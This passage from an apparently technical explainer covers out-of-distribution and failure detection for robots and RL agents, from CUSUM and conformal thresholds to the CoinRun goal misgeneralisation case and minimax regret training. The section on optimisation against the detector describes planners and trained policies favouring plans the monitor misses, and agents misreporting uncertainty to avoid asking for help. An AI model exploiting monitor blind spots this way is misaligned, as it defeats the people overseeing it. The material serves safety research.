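If the robot pushes a plate and the predictions range from 8 to 12 cm, a movement of 3 cm scores $5^2=25$ because the nearest prediction is 5 cm away. A movement of 9 cm scores close to zero if at least one prediction is near 9 cm. Taking the minimum over the predictions therefore allows for chance, since any outcome that was likely under the models counts as familiar.

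Ensemble disagreement is a different score because it does not use the observed outcome. Huang, Cai and colleagues tried three scores on a single world model. Uncertainty about the next image caught 4.1% of failures from the wrist camera, and the error of one prediction caught 19.7%. The third score, which was successful, inferred the random noise that would have generated the observed image and measured how extreme that noise was. They suggest that comparing the image with a single prediction can penalise normal variation.

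### Combining scores over time

A worn joint may never produce a remarkable reading, only readings that are slightly too high for a long time. The *cumulative-sum test*, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k).$$

Here $e_t$ is the monitored quantity, $\nu$ is its average on familiar data, and $k$ is a small allowance. Suppose $\nu=1$, $k=0.25$ and the alarm threshold is 5. On familiar data the sum tends to fall by 0.25 per step, so it stays near zero. If wear raises the average reading to 1.5, the sum grows by about 0.25 per step and reaches the threshold after about 20 steps. A single stray reading of 3 adds 1.75, which disappears in about seven steps.

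*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes the cumulative sum as an application of Abraham Wald's sequential test. Wald's test keeps a running ratio of how likely the data are after a change to how likely they are without one, and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or a lower boundary. For a 1% rate of false alarms and a 5% rate of misses, the upper boundary is about 95, so seven independent readings that are each twice as likely after a change would cross it. But the builder has to specify what readings look like after the change, which is difficult when nobody has seen the change before. The cumulative sum above needs only the familiar average and an allowance.

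A cruder option is to wait for three alarms in a row. If the detector catches an unfamiliar step 95% of the time, independently at each step, this takes 3.3 steps on average. If it catches 30% of them, it takes about 50. The acceptable delay depends on how soon the robot could do something irreversible. At ten steps a second, a twenty-step delay lasts two seconds, which is soon enough to discover a worn joint but long enough for the robot to sweep a jigsaw off the table.

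### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander, a standard test problem in which a policy fires one of three engines, or none, to land a craft gently. They trained one policy and fitted every detector to the same 30 clean flights. They recorded 20 flights with each of nine faults. Flights lasted up to 500 steps, and each fault began at step 166. They added five of the faults to the recorded observations after the flight. The other four acted during the flight, so the policy had to respond to them.

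The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector scores a random faulty step above a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table averages each detector's results over the nine faults. The false-alarm column gives the share of clean steps that would set off an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty ones. The delays were measured at a different threshold, set in advance for each detector from clean data.

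| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble dynamics error | Surprise about the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Summary statistics of a recent window | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | Rarity under a smoothed density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of the models' predictions | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
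| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding compressed input | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the familiar average | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Speed of departure from similar flights | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Accumulated small deviations | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

No detector was best for every fault, and some faults were hard for all of them.

| Fault | Best-ranking detector | AUROC | Its delay in steps |
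|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings dropping to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled across time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Delayed readings | Ensemble dynamics error | 0.697 | 323 |
| Stuck engine control | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
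| Exaggerated movement | Ensemble dynamics error | 0.927 | 297 |
| Exaggerated movement with the main engine only | Ensemble dynamics error | 0.636 | 334 |
| Gradually exaggerated movement | Ensemble dynamics error | 0.869 | 326 |

Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is an ordinary state that arrives late. Smaller faults are also harder to detect. Ensemble dynamics error had an AUROC of 0.61 when movements were 15% larger than normal, compared with 0.93 when they were 2.2 times their normal size.

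The detector with the highest AUROC was also the slowest to raise an alarm, with an average delay of 272 steps. That average mixes late alarms with missing ones, because Mittag and colleagues recorded a delay of 334 steps, the number remaining after each fault began, whenever a detector raised no alarm. The detector was slow because they set the threshold at the highest score on held-out clean data, and many faulty steps scored above the matching clean step but below that maximum. For exaggerated movement, a builder would probably prefer time-series features, which had an AUROC of 0.899 and raised an alarm after 27 steps instead of 297.

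A short delay can also be misleading. The cumulative sum had the shortest delay for the main-engine fault, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, so it ranked faulty steps no better than chance. Its early alarm was therefore not evidence that it had recognised the fault. It also did not come first for the gradual fault, which should suit the method well. Its performance depends heavily on the quantity it accumulates. Accumulating ensemble dynamics error might reduce the delays of the detector that uses that error, but the combination would need its own test.

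### Comparing scores at matched times

A lander near the ground behaves differently from one high above it, so a detector's scores can rise during a normal flight. Comparing steps after the fault with steps before it would then count this rise as successful detection. Even using the step number as the score would give an AUROC of 1.

Mittag and colleagues avoid this by comparing each faulty step with the same step of a clean flight that started from the same random seed. The clock gives both steps the same score, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. With this correction, the AUROC of Lyapunov divergence dropped from 0.901 to 0.539. Even on clean flights, Lyapunov divergence ranked late steps above early ones 81% of the time. For the table-clearing robot, the equivalent mistake would be to compare a half-cleared table in the test with full tables in the training data.

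Matching doesn't isolate the fault itself, because a fault during flight also changes where the lander goes. Kernel density did well on the stuck engine control because the lander ended up in unusual states. In a real craft, detecting the fault at that point might be too late.

These rankings come from one policy in one environment, and other tests have produced different results. Aljaafari and colleagues' detector summarises the last ten readings by their mean and by how similar the latest reading is to the others. On a pole-balancing task with correlated sensor noise, it had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for ensemble dynamics error. The order reversed on a simulated arm with severe faults in its actions, where ensemble dynamics error scored 0.95 to 0.99 and their detector 0.65 to 0.72. Aljaafari and colleagues labelled steps as familiar or unfamiliar by whether they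 came before or after the fault, so drift within an episode may have influenced these figures. Their detector trained in about two seconds and the ensemble in four minutes, so a builder can easily try both.

### Rare events and long episodes

AUROC does not account for how rare unfamiliar situations are. Suppose the robot takes 10,000 steps, of which 10 are unfamiliar, and its detector catches 95% of unfamiliar steps with false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. The detector will raise about 9.5 true alarms and 500 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms will be true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%. The two best detectors on the lunar lander had a false-alarm rate of 38%, which would produce nearly 3,800 false alarms here.

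Long episodes also make a false alarm more likely. A threshold at the 99th percentile of familiar scores, the kind of percentile rule that Wang and colleagues use during training, gives a false alarm on 1% of familiar steps. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a familiar 500-step episode is $1-0.99^{500}$, or about 99%. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per step. Real scores are usually correlated from one step to the next, so false alarms tend to come in bursts and fewer episodes contain one. The builder needs to look at whole episodes to find out how many fewer.

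### Thresholds from successful episodes

*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold from whole episodes, which avoids any assumption about how steps are related. The builder collects $N$ successful episodes, records the highest score in each, and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest as $s_{(1)},\dots,s_{(N)}$. For a permitted false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ per episode, the threshold is

$$s_{(\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil)}.$$

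Huang, Cai and colleagues used 19 successful runs for each task and $\alpha=0.05$, so the threshold was the highest of the 19 peaks. The only assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the new successful run and the 19 old ones are equally likely to have come in any order. The new run's peak then has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest. Guaranteeing a 5% false-alarm rate with a threshold taken from the data requires at least 19 runs, and guaranteeing 1% requires at least 99.

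The guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the builder might have collected. If the runs are independent, a set of 19 runs has about a 14% chance of producing a threshold whose real false-alarm rate is above 10%. In the surgical experiment, the wrist-camera detector raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs, both in the same task. Across four training runs, the detector's false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%, and it caught 93.4% of failures. The mean delay for failures the main version caught was 0.98 seconds.

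A single threshold has to be high enough for the part of a task where scores normally peak. If scores normally reach 10 while the gripper closes and 2 while it carries a mug, a score of 6 during carrying goes unnoticed. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore let the threshold vary with time, as $\eta_t=\mu_t+h_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at step $t$ and $h_t$ is a margin. They choose the margins so that a new successful run stays below the threshold at every step with probability $1-\alpha$. When Huang, Cai and colleagues tried a similar threshold, false alarms fell from 2.5% to zero, but detection also fell from 95.6% to 87.5%.

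Xu and colleagues tested nine scoring methods on simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The best methods averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy a builder can expect, because a builder has to choose a method before seeing the results.

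Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Xu and colleagues trained the robot to clean with white and grey towels, then gave it a green one. In another task, it had to fold a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula lying nearby. Most methods did worse with thresholds set in the familiar conditions, and some raised an alarm in nearly every run, including successful ones. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but a robot has no such runs when it first encounters those conditions.

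Whether an alarm in a successful run is false depends on the detector's purpose. The robot usually failed with the green towel, but in some runs it cleaned up the spill anyway, so in those runs the towel was unfamiliar but didn't cause a failure. *FIDeL*, the system in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026), handles such cases in two stages. A conformal threshold flags anomalies, and then a model that processes images and text discards the harmless ones. This filter can also discard alarms that matter. If the detector catches 95% of the important cases and the filter keeps 90% of those, about 86% remain. If the filter, like the proxy, is built on the assumption that loose objects belong in the cupboard, it would discard an alarm about the jigsaw. Models that process images and text are also not necessarily reliable monitors. The small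 one that Huang, Cai and colleagues tested by itself caught at most 20% of failures and raised false alarms in at least 12% of successful runs.

### Guarantees about detection

A conformal threshold limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector will catch anything. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) aim to guarantee detection instead. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, they train five networks to reconstruct the next state from the current one, and raise an alarm when all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold. They set the threshold at a low percentile, $\delta$, of the errors on transitions from the training environment, and state that this guarantees a detection rate of $1-\delta$.

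With $\delta=0.05$, the threshold is the 5th percentile of ordinary errors. A single network would detect at least 95% of unfamiliar transitions if their errors were at least as large as ordinary ones. The calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions, so they can't support that assumption. A jammed arm might violate it, because a next state identical to the current one could be unusually easy to reconstruct.

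The detector also raises many false alarms, since 95% of ordinary transitions exceed the same threshold. Requiring all five networks to agree would reduce that share to 77% if their errors were independent, but it would weaken the detection guarantee in the same way. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate.

The score is still useful without the guarantee. Its overall AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 in four simulated environments. On a lunar lander with altered gravity, wind or actions, its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.65 for ensemble dynamics error.

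### Detectors for language-model agents

A language-model agent that books travel or edits files produces a sequence of steps that a detector can monitor. *TrajAD* (2026) treats each thought, action and resulting observation as one unit and halts the agent before the next step when it finds an anomaly, which matters most when that next step is a payment or a deletion. The researchers created anomalous examples by altering a correct sequence and then completing it from the point of the change. General-purpose language models struggled to tell these sequences from normal ones, while the specialised detector was better at recognising them and at locating the faulty step.

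Ordinary anomaly scores seem to transfer badly to this setting. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found that autoencoders and similarity searches on standard text embeddings did not detect when a plan was unsuited to its task or its steps were in the wrong order. The paper's own detector, a trained model that reads the steps in sequence, ran more than 17 times faster than a language model used as a judge.

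Both systems check for flawed plans rather than unfamiliar situations, so they could miss an agent that follows an orderly plan to delete files its user wanted to keep. *TrajAD* was also trained on examples of anomalies, whereas the detectors for surgery and towel folding were trained only on successes, so its builder has more reason to check whether it detects kinds of anomaly missing from those examples.

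### Testing on shifts kept out of development

To get some idea of how a detector handles unexpected shifts, a builder can sort the known shifts into families, such as new objects, poor lighting, sensor faults and people interfering. The builder chooses the features, score and threshold using all the families but one, tests the detector on the family left out, and repeats this for each family. Once the builder has changed the detector in response to a result, that family no longer provides an independent test, so it is worth saving one until the end.

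None of the 20 kinds of failure used to test the surgical detector appeared in its training or calibration data. It caught 98.7% of the failures that the researchers caused deliberately but only 87.8% of those that arose naturally, so testing on deliberate failures may overstate how well a detector works. It also caught only 13 of 20 cases in which the robot misaligned a ring with its post, a weakness that the overall rate does not show.

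A detector that misses nothing in a small test may still have a high miss rate. If it misses a share $p$ of cases, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.01$ and $n=300$, this is about 5%, so 300 trials without a miss give roughly 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. At the same confidence level, 20 trials without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%, and ten with a rate of up to 26%. These figures assume independent trials, and 300 consecutive frames of one jigsaw are closer to one trial than to 300.

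The builder should keep checking false alarms after deployment. If the threshold allows alarms in 5% of ordinary episodes, 40 such episodes should produce about two. Eight or more would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time, so the home probably differs from the calibration runs and the builder should review the threshold.

Misses are harder to count because they produce no alarm to investigate. The 1% limit applies only to the kind of shift tested in the 300 trials. A detector that passed with jigsaws would need separate trials with unfinished chess games. Some shifts may not change anything the detector monitors.

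## Why detectors miss unfamiliar situations

If a detector gives an unfamiliar situation the same score as a familiar one, moving its threshold only trades misses for false alarms. The scores can match when the detail that matters takes up little of the input, or when the agent's network has stopped representing it. Both problems seem to have occurred in CoinRun, a video game that is a standard test case for goal misgeneralisation.

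### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent jumps over walls and gaps, avoids enemies, and earns 10 points if it reaches a coin and nothing otherwise. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Plaut reports in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the agent collects it about 95% of the time by the end of training. When the designers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignores it and continues to the right-hand wall, still clearing the obstacles.

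In training, the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to get the coin or to reach the right-hand wall. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced this test, therefore treats the failure as unavoidable unless the learning algorithm happens to favour the intended goal.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and colleagues tested whether such an agent could recognise the problem and ask for help. In place of a human supervisor, they used a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the second chose its action for that step. They ran each method on 1,000 test levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking for help, because the cost of a supervisor's time varies too much between applications to fix in advance.

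They first tried five signals based on the agent's action probabilities: the probability of the most likely action, the probability of the action it picked, the *logits* of those two actions (the network's raw scores before conversion to probabilities), and the entropy of the whole distribution. They set thresholds using percentiles of the same signals in training.

All five signals improved on the unaided agent, with no significant difference between them. But the agent made most of its requests at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely asked when it reached the coin. This is expected of an agent that has learned to run right, because a coin halfway along gives it no reason to hesitate. The overall rate of asking also gave little sign of the shift. A threshold at the 20th percentile of training scores produced requests on close to 20% of steps, so the agent was hardly less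 certain of its actions than in training.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, Deep-SVDD. It trains a network to pack the representations of familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere, then scores new observations by their distance from the centre. With the game image as input, it did only slightly better than the action signals. It did clearly better with the agent's features, taken from the layer just before the policy's output. Even then, its requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

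Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did significantly better than the action signals and about as well as the anomaly detector. Random requests probably helped because they came early. If an agent asks with 10% probability at each step and reaches the coin after 30 steps, it has a 96% chance of having had help by then.

To find out how much better a method could do, the researchers used the test levels themselves to train two policies that decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method, but they are no use in practice because designers don't have the deployment levels in advance.

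| Input to the trained asking policy | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| Agent's own features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The policy that used the image learned to ask about the coin, while the one that used the agent's features tended to ask near ledges. Many coins were on ledges, so asking there was a good strategy for a policy with no information about coins. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't capture the coin's existence. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the features might contain information about the coin in a form that was harder to learn from than the information about ledges.

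Plaut also describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, in which the supervisor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Deep-SVDD and an ensemble did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to hand over control. The two best methods were asking at random on each step and asking when the agent's most likely action had a low probability. The second had done poorly in 2024. The rule change may explain the improvement, because a supervisor who takes over at the far wall and stays in control can go back for the coin.

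All the methods had only moderate success, and Plaut points out that asking for help at random works here only because reaching the wall does no harm. If an agent asks at random on 1% of steps and pursuing the wrong goal causes damage after ten steps, the damage will occur before the agent has asked for help in about 90% of episodes.

### Small details and lost features

One possible reason for the poor results with images is that the coin takes up very few pixels. Suppose an image has 4,096 pixels, each of which varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and a detector adds up the squared deviations. For ordinary images, the total averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. A misplaced coin that covers 16 pixels and changes each by 2 raises the average by only 64, which gives an AUROC of about 0.69.

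If a detector looked only at those 16 pixels, its total would normally be around 16, with a standard deviation of 5.7, and the coin would raise it to 80. It would detect the coin almost perfectly, but its builder would have to know where to look. Scanning the image patch by patch would recover much of the benefit in this idealised case, but in a real game walls, enemies and backgrounds also change from patch to patch, and most of those changes are harmless.

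The agent's own features are more compact, but a detector can't recover what they leave out. If the network $\phi$ gives two situations the same features, then for any score $g$,

$$\phi(s)=\phi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; g(\phi(s))=g(\phi(s')).$$

If a network represents a familiar and an unfamiliar situation in the same way, no threshold on that representation can separate them, however much data the builder uses to set it. In CoinRun, an agent that already represents the right-hand wall earns no extra reward in training by also representing the coin, so training does not push the network to keep information about the coin.

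The builder therefore has to choose between an image that contains the coin among thousands of irrelevant pixels and features that may omit it. Features from a separate network trained to recognise many kinds of object would be a sensible compromise. A network trained to reconstruct the whole image is less clearly an improvement, because leaving out a small coin can have little effect on its reconstruction error.

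### Novelty that matters and novelty that doesn't

The table-clearing robot's detector can flag a harmless change that looks very unfamiliar, such as a new colour of mug, and miss an important change that looks ordinary. If someone leaves a white mug of fresh coffee on the table, the camera image will be much like the training data, but the robot should not clear it. Lowering the detector's threshold to catch the coffee would produce even more alarms about colour.

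Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, call a change a *nuisance* if the required action stays the same, as when someone rephrases an instruction, and *counterfactual* if the required action changes, as when two objects swap places. They tested two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Within every group of tasks, both models did better under each kind of nuisance change than under either kind of counterfactual change. Swapping objects or asking for a new target reduced success by at least 42 percentage points compared with familiar tasks.

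In 69% of 381 attempts at altered tasks, π0.5 repeated the original task, performed another task from its training, or mixed familiar tasks. When told to put a plate on a cabinet, for example, the robot could grasp a bowl cleanly and put that there instead. It carried out the altered task, at least approximately, in 27% of attempts, and only 4% ended in incoherent movement.

The robot still used its camera. In nine tests, the researchers swapped two objects and also moved the target by 10 cm. Each time, the robot adjusted for the shift but reached for the object that now stood in the target's old place.

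Chen and colleagues studied policies rather than detectors, but their results suggest that a detector trained on movements from successful runs would often miss these failures, because moving the bowl is a successful run under a different instruction. The detector would have to check whether the instruction, the scene and the movement fit together. If training includes ten instructions and ten scenes but only ten of the 100 possible pairs, a detector that scores instructions and scenes separately won't flag the other 90 as unfamiliar.

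Orderly behaviour is also common in simpler agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes. They then had each agent choose between two objects in 276 pairings, many of them new. Using some of each agent's choices, they fitted one score per object for that agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency, so an agent's steady pursuit of a goal is poor evidence that it is in a familiar situation.

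### No detector covers every shift

A detector with a limited false-alarm rate can flag only a small share of familiar readings, so its builder must decide which readings should trigger an alarm. Suppose a sensor's ordinary readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the chance that each of three alarm rules catches a faulty reading, when each rule raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary readings.

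| Alarm rule | Average shifts to +2 | Average shifts to −2 | Sensor sticks near 0 (standard deviation 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading above 1.64 | 64% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Reading above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| Reading within 0.063 of 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 47% |

A builder should choose the top rule if they expect the average to rise, and the bottom rule if they expect the sensor to stick. Collecting more ordinary readings would measure the normal distribution more precisely but would not reveal which fault to expect. In 2022, Fang and colleagues studied the general question of when out-of-distribution detection is learnable, and found that it is not learnable without restrictions on the possible shifts. It is therefore unsurprising that no detector came first for every fault in Mittag and colleagues' lunar-lander results.

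An alarm that triggers on low probability density would also miss the stuck sensor, because readings near 0 have the highest density. Nalisnick and colleagues reported a similar failure in 2018, in which density models assigned higher density to images from a different dataset than to images like their training data.

A density model can more easily assign a foreign image a higher density than an ordinary one when images have many dimensions. If an image consists of 1,000 independent values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the squares of an ordinary image's values add up to about 1,000. For a foreign image whose values have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the total is about 250. The foreign image's log density is therefore higher by about $(1000-250)/2=375$, even though the training distribution would almost never produce it.

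The builder can add an alarm for densities that are too high. The alarm would catch the foreign image, but it would miss an image with one value of 31.6 and 999 values of zero, because the squares of those values also add up to about 1,000. Each repair assumes something about how unfamiliar images will differ from familiar ones. These assumptions may be reasonable, and a builder who knows how cameras fail or what families leave on tables should use that knowledge. But the detector's success on those shifts is weak evidence that it will catch others.

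### Optimisation against the detector

So far, the unfamiliar situations have arisen independently of the detector. But an agent that searches for high-scoring plans may end up favouring those its detector misses. Suppose the table-clearing robot considers 1,000 plans, rejects any that raise an alarm, and carries out the highest-scoring plan left. Sixty of the plans exploit errors in the proxy and have the highest scores, and the detector catches each of these with 95% probability, independently of the others. On average, three get through. The chance that the detector catches all 60 is $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%, so the robot carries out a plan that exploits the proxy about 95% of the time.

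Planning can select for the detector's errors, which is the optimiser's curse applied to the detector. A miss rate measured on randomly chosen plans can therefore be badly misleading. Training can have the same effect over a longer period. If each alarm reduces the agent's reward, the policy can improve its score by avoiding unfamiliar situations or by moving towards those that the detector misses. A builder can watch for this by keeping a second detector out of both planning and training. If its alarms become more frequent while the main detector's become rarer, the agent is probably exploiting the main detector's errors.

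Relying on an agent to report its own doubts is also difficult because, as Plaut accepts, a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He sees asking for help as part of training an agent to be uncertain about its objective, so that it has a reason to ask, not as a way to catch an agent that already has a bad objective. Questioning the agent may not work either. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent.

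### Testing for missed shifts

The CoinRun results suggest comparing any detector with random alarms at the same rate. If the detector does no better, its alarms are no use for deciding when to ask. The builder should also record whether each alarm came before or after the mistake, because total reward can hide the difference. All five action signals raised the agent's reward, even though most of the requests they triggered came too late to help much.

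Comparing a change that matters to the task with one that doesn't can show what a detector responds to. The table-clearing robot's builder could photograph a white mug empty and then full of coffee, then photograph an empty purple mug in the same place. If the alarm rate rises for the purple mug but not for the full one, the detector is responding to the wrong kind of novelty.

When a detector relies on the agent's features, the builder can test those features by training a small classifier to predict from them whether the mug is full. If the classifier does no better than chance on new images, a detector built on the same features is unlikely to do better. If the classifier does well, the detector may still fail, because it may give little weight to the information the classifier found. All these tests also require the builder to have anticipated that coffee might matter.

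### Training on situations that separate the goals

The main remedy is to train on situations that distinguish the intended goal from its alternatives. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show that a few such situations may not be enough. Their example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" nearly always earns the same reward as "go to the cheese".

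Suppose the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and a mouse that always goes to the corner loses 0.8 points in each of those, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average loss is 0.008. If training stops once a policy is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it can stop with this mouse. In a deployment where the cheese is somewhere else in 90% of mazes, the mouse's average loss is 0.72.

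The researchers propose judging a policy by its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for a particular maze. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in maze $\theta$, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

The goal of *minimax regret* training is to minimise a policy's largest regret. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0.8 in some mazes, so it exceeds a tolerance of 0.02 however rare those mazes are.

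The guarantee has a short proof when the policy can observe which maze it is in. One policy could then act optimally in every maze, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. Any policy within 0.02 of that optimum has a regret of at most 0.02 in each maze, and so on average over any mixture of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a slightly modified bound for agents that observe only part of their environment.

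Minimising regret works better than maximising the worst reward. An adversary that looks for low rewards could choose mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese. Both the corner-seeking mouse and the intended one would score zero in these mazes, so neither would learn anything from them. Regret in those mazes is also zero, so an adversary that looks for high regret would instead choose mazes where a better policy would have earned more reward.

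In practice, a second program proposes mazes with high estimated regret, and the agent trains on them. The researchers compared this with training on a fixed random mixture in several computer-generated grid worlds. Agents trained on the fixed mixture misgeneralised when the distinguishing mazes were rare. The regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often, but they still did not find the minimax policy in every case. Such failures are consistent with the theory, whose guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the proposed mazes fall short of the highest regret.

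Chen and colleagues applied the same principle to robots by adding demonstrations in which one instruction requires different actions in different scenes. On a physical robot arm, they compared training on 400 demonstrations in a single layout with training on 400 spread over four layouts. When objects were in positions absent from both sets, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts after training on one layout and 30 after training on four. Training on matched pairs of demonstrations together raised this to 35. Using more of the original demonstrations was a poor substitute, since in simulation, increasing them from 25% to 100% of the set still left success on counterfactual changes at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks.

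The scenes also have to look different. In one early attempt, the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the required action but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%, because the robot could not clearly tell from the image which action to take.

Even the improved robots learned only the distinctions that the new data contained. In one group of tasks, the added demonstrations varied the destination but always involved a bowl. When the instruction named a new destination, the robot wrongly put the bowl at the original one in 3 of 30 attempts, down from 29 of 30 before the added demonstrations. But the robot still picked up the bowl when the instruction named a different object.

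Brown and Young found that preferences from an early stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal, and that reversing the order of two similar goals could change the final preferences considerably. Designers therefore can't assume that adding distinguishing situations late in training will erase a goal the agent has already learned.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing situations. This holds for cheese in a simulated maze but not for the table-clearing robot's proxy. By that proxy, leaving a jigsaw on the table has a regret of up to 300 points, so minimax training would teach the robot to clear jigsaws more dependably. The designers would first have to correct the reward for jigsaws, which they can do only if they have thought of jigsaws. The method also needs access to distinguishing situations before deployment.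 When there are none, the researchers suggest other approaches, such as having the agent ask for help.

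## Choosing the action after an alarm

If the detector raises an alarm when the table-clearing robot first sees a jigsaw, the robot could stop, ask somebody, hand over control, slow down, return to a state it has practised in, or carry on with steps it can undo. Each of these responses is unsafe in some situations.

| Response | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Stop | Standing still does harm, as in a motorway lane or with a hot pan in the gripper |
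| Ask | The harm happens before an answer arrives, or the helper can't see what matters |
| Hand over control | The person isn't paying attention, or has to take over halfway through a movement |
| Slow down | The danger grows with time, as when a pan boils over, or others expect normal speed |
| Return to a familiar state | The way back does damage, or the familiar state is wrong for this situation |
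| Continue with reversible steps | The robot misjudges what it can undo |

Designers can combine these responses. The robot can ask about the jigsaw and put the mugs away while it waits, because anyone can take a mug back out of the cupboard. But reversibility is easy to misjudge. If the robot cleared the jigsaw away, it could carry all 300 pieces back to the table but couldn't restore the half-finished picture.

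An agent can learn something about reversibility from the order of events. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that does this. If one state always comes before another in the records, the method infers that the agent can't return from the second to the first. Recordings in which a half-finished jigsaw goes into its box and never comes out that way would teach the robot to leave it alone, but it has no such recordings because its training homes had no jigsaws.

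### Returning to familiar states

An agent that learns from fixed records never practises in states outside them, so one unfamiliar state often leads to another. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, train the policy to find its way back. They add random noise to a recorded state $s$ to produce an off-course state $\hat s$. A learned model $M$ predicts where the policy would go from there, and training penalises the distance between that prediction and the state $s'$ that came next in the records:

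$$\frac{e^{\alpha V(s')}}{e^{\alpha V(s)}}\,\big\lVert M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s)) - s'\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $V$ is the estimated value of a state, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the agent prefers to return to good states. With $\alpha=1$, a recorded step that raises the value by 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a step that leaves it unchanged. Earlier methods steered the agent towards familiar states whether they were good or bad.

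On a simulated running robot, the policy that Mao and colleagues trained stayed almost entirely within the recorded states. Policies trained with conservative Q-learning and another standard method strayed into unfamiliar states with very low values. Mao and colleagues also report that their method coped better with disturbances.

This kind of recovery works well when a gust of wind or a passing child has knocked the robot off course. It would work poorly for the jigsaw, because the values come from the proxy and would steer the robot towards an empty table. Adding noise to recorded states also produces only small variations on them, such as a mug a few centimetres out of place.

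### When to ask and when to stop

A simple calculation can settle whether to act, ask or stop. Say that success is worth 1 point, failure costs 20, asking costs 0.2, and the helper is always right. If the robot's chance of failure is $p$, the expected values are

$$\text{act: } (1-p)-20p = 1-21p, \qquad \text{ask: } 1-0.2 = 0.8, \qquad \text{stop: } 0.$$

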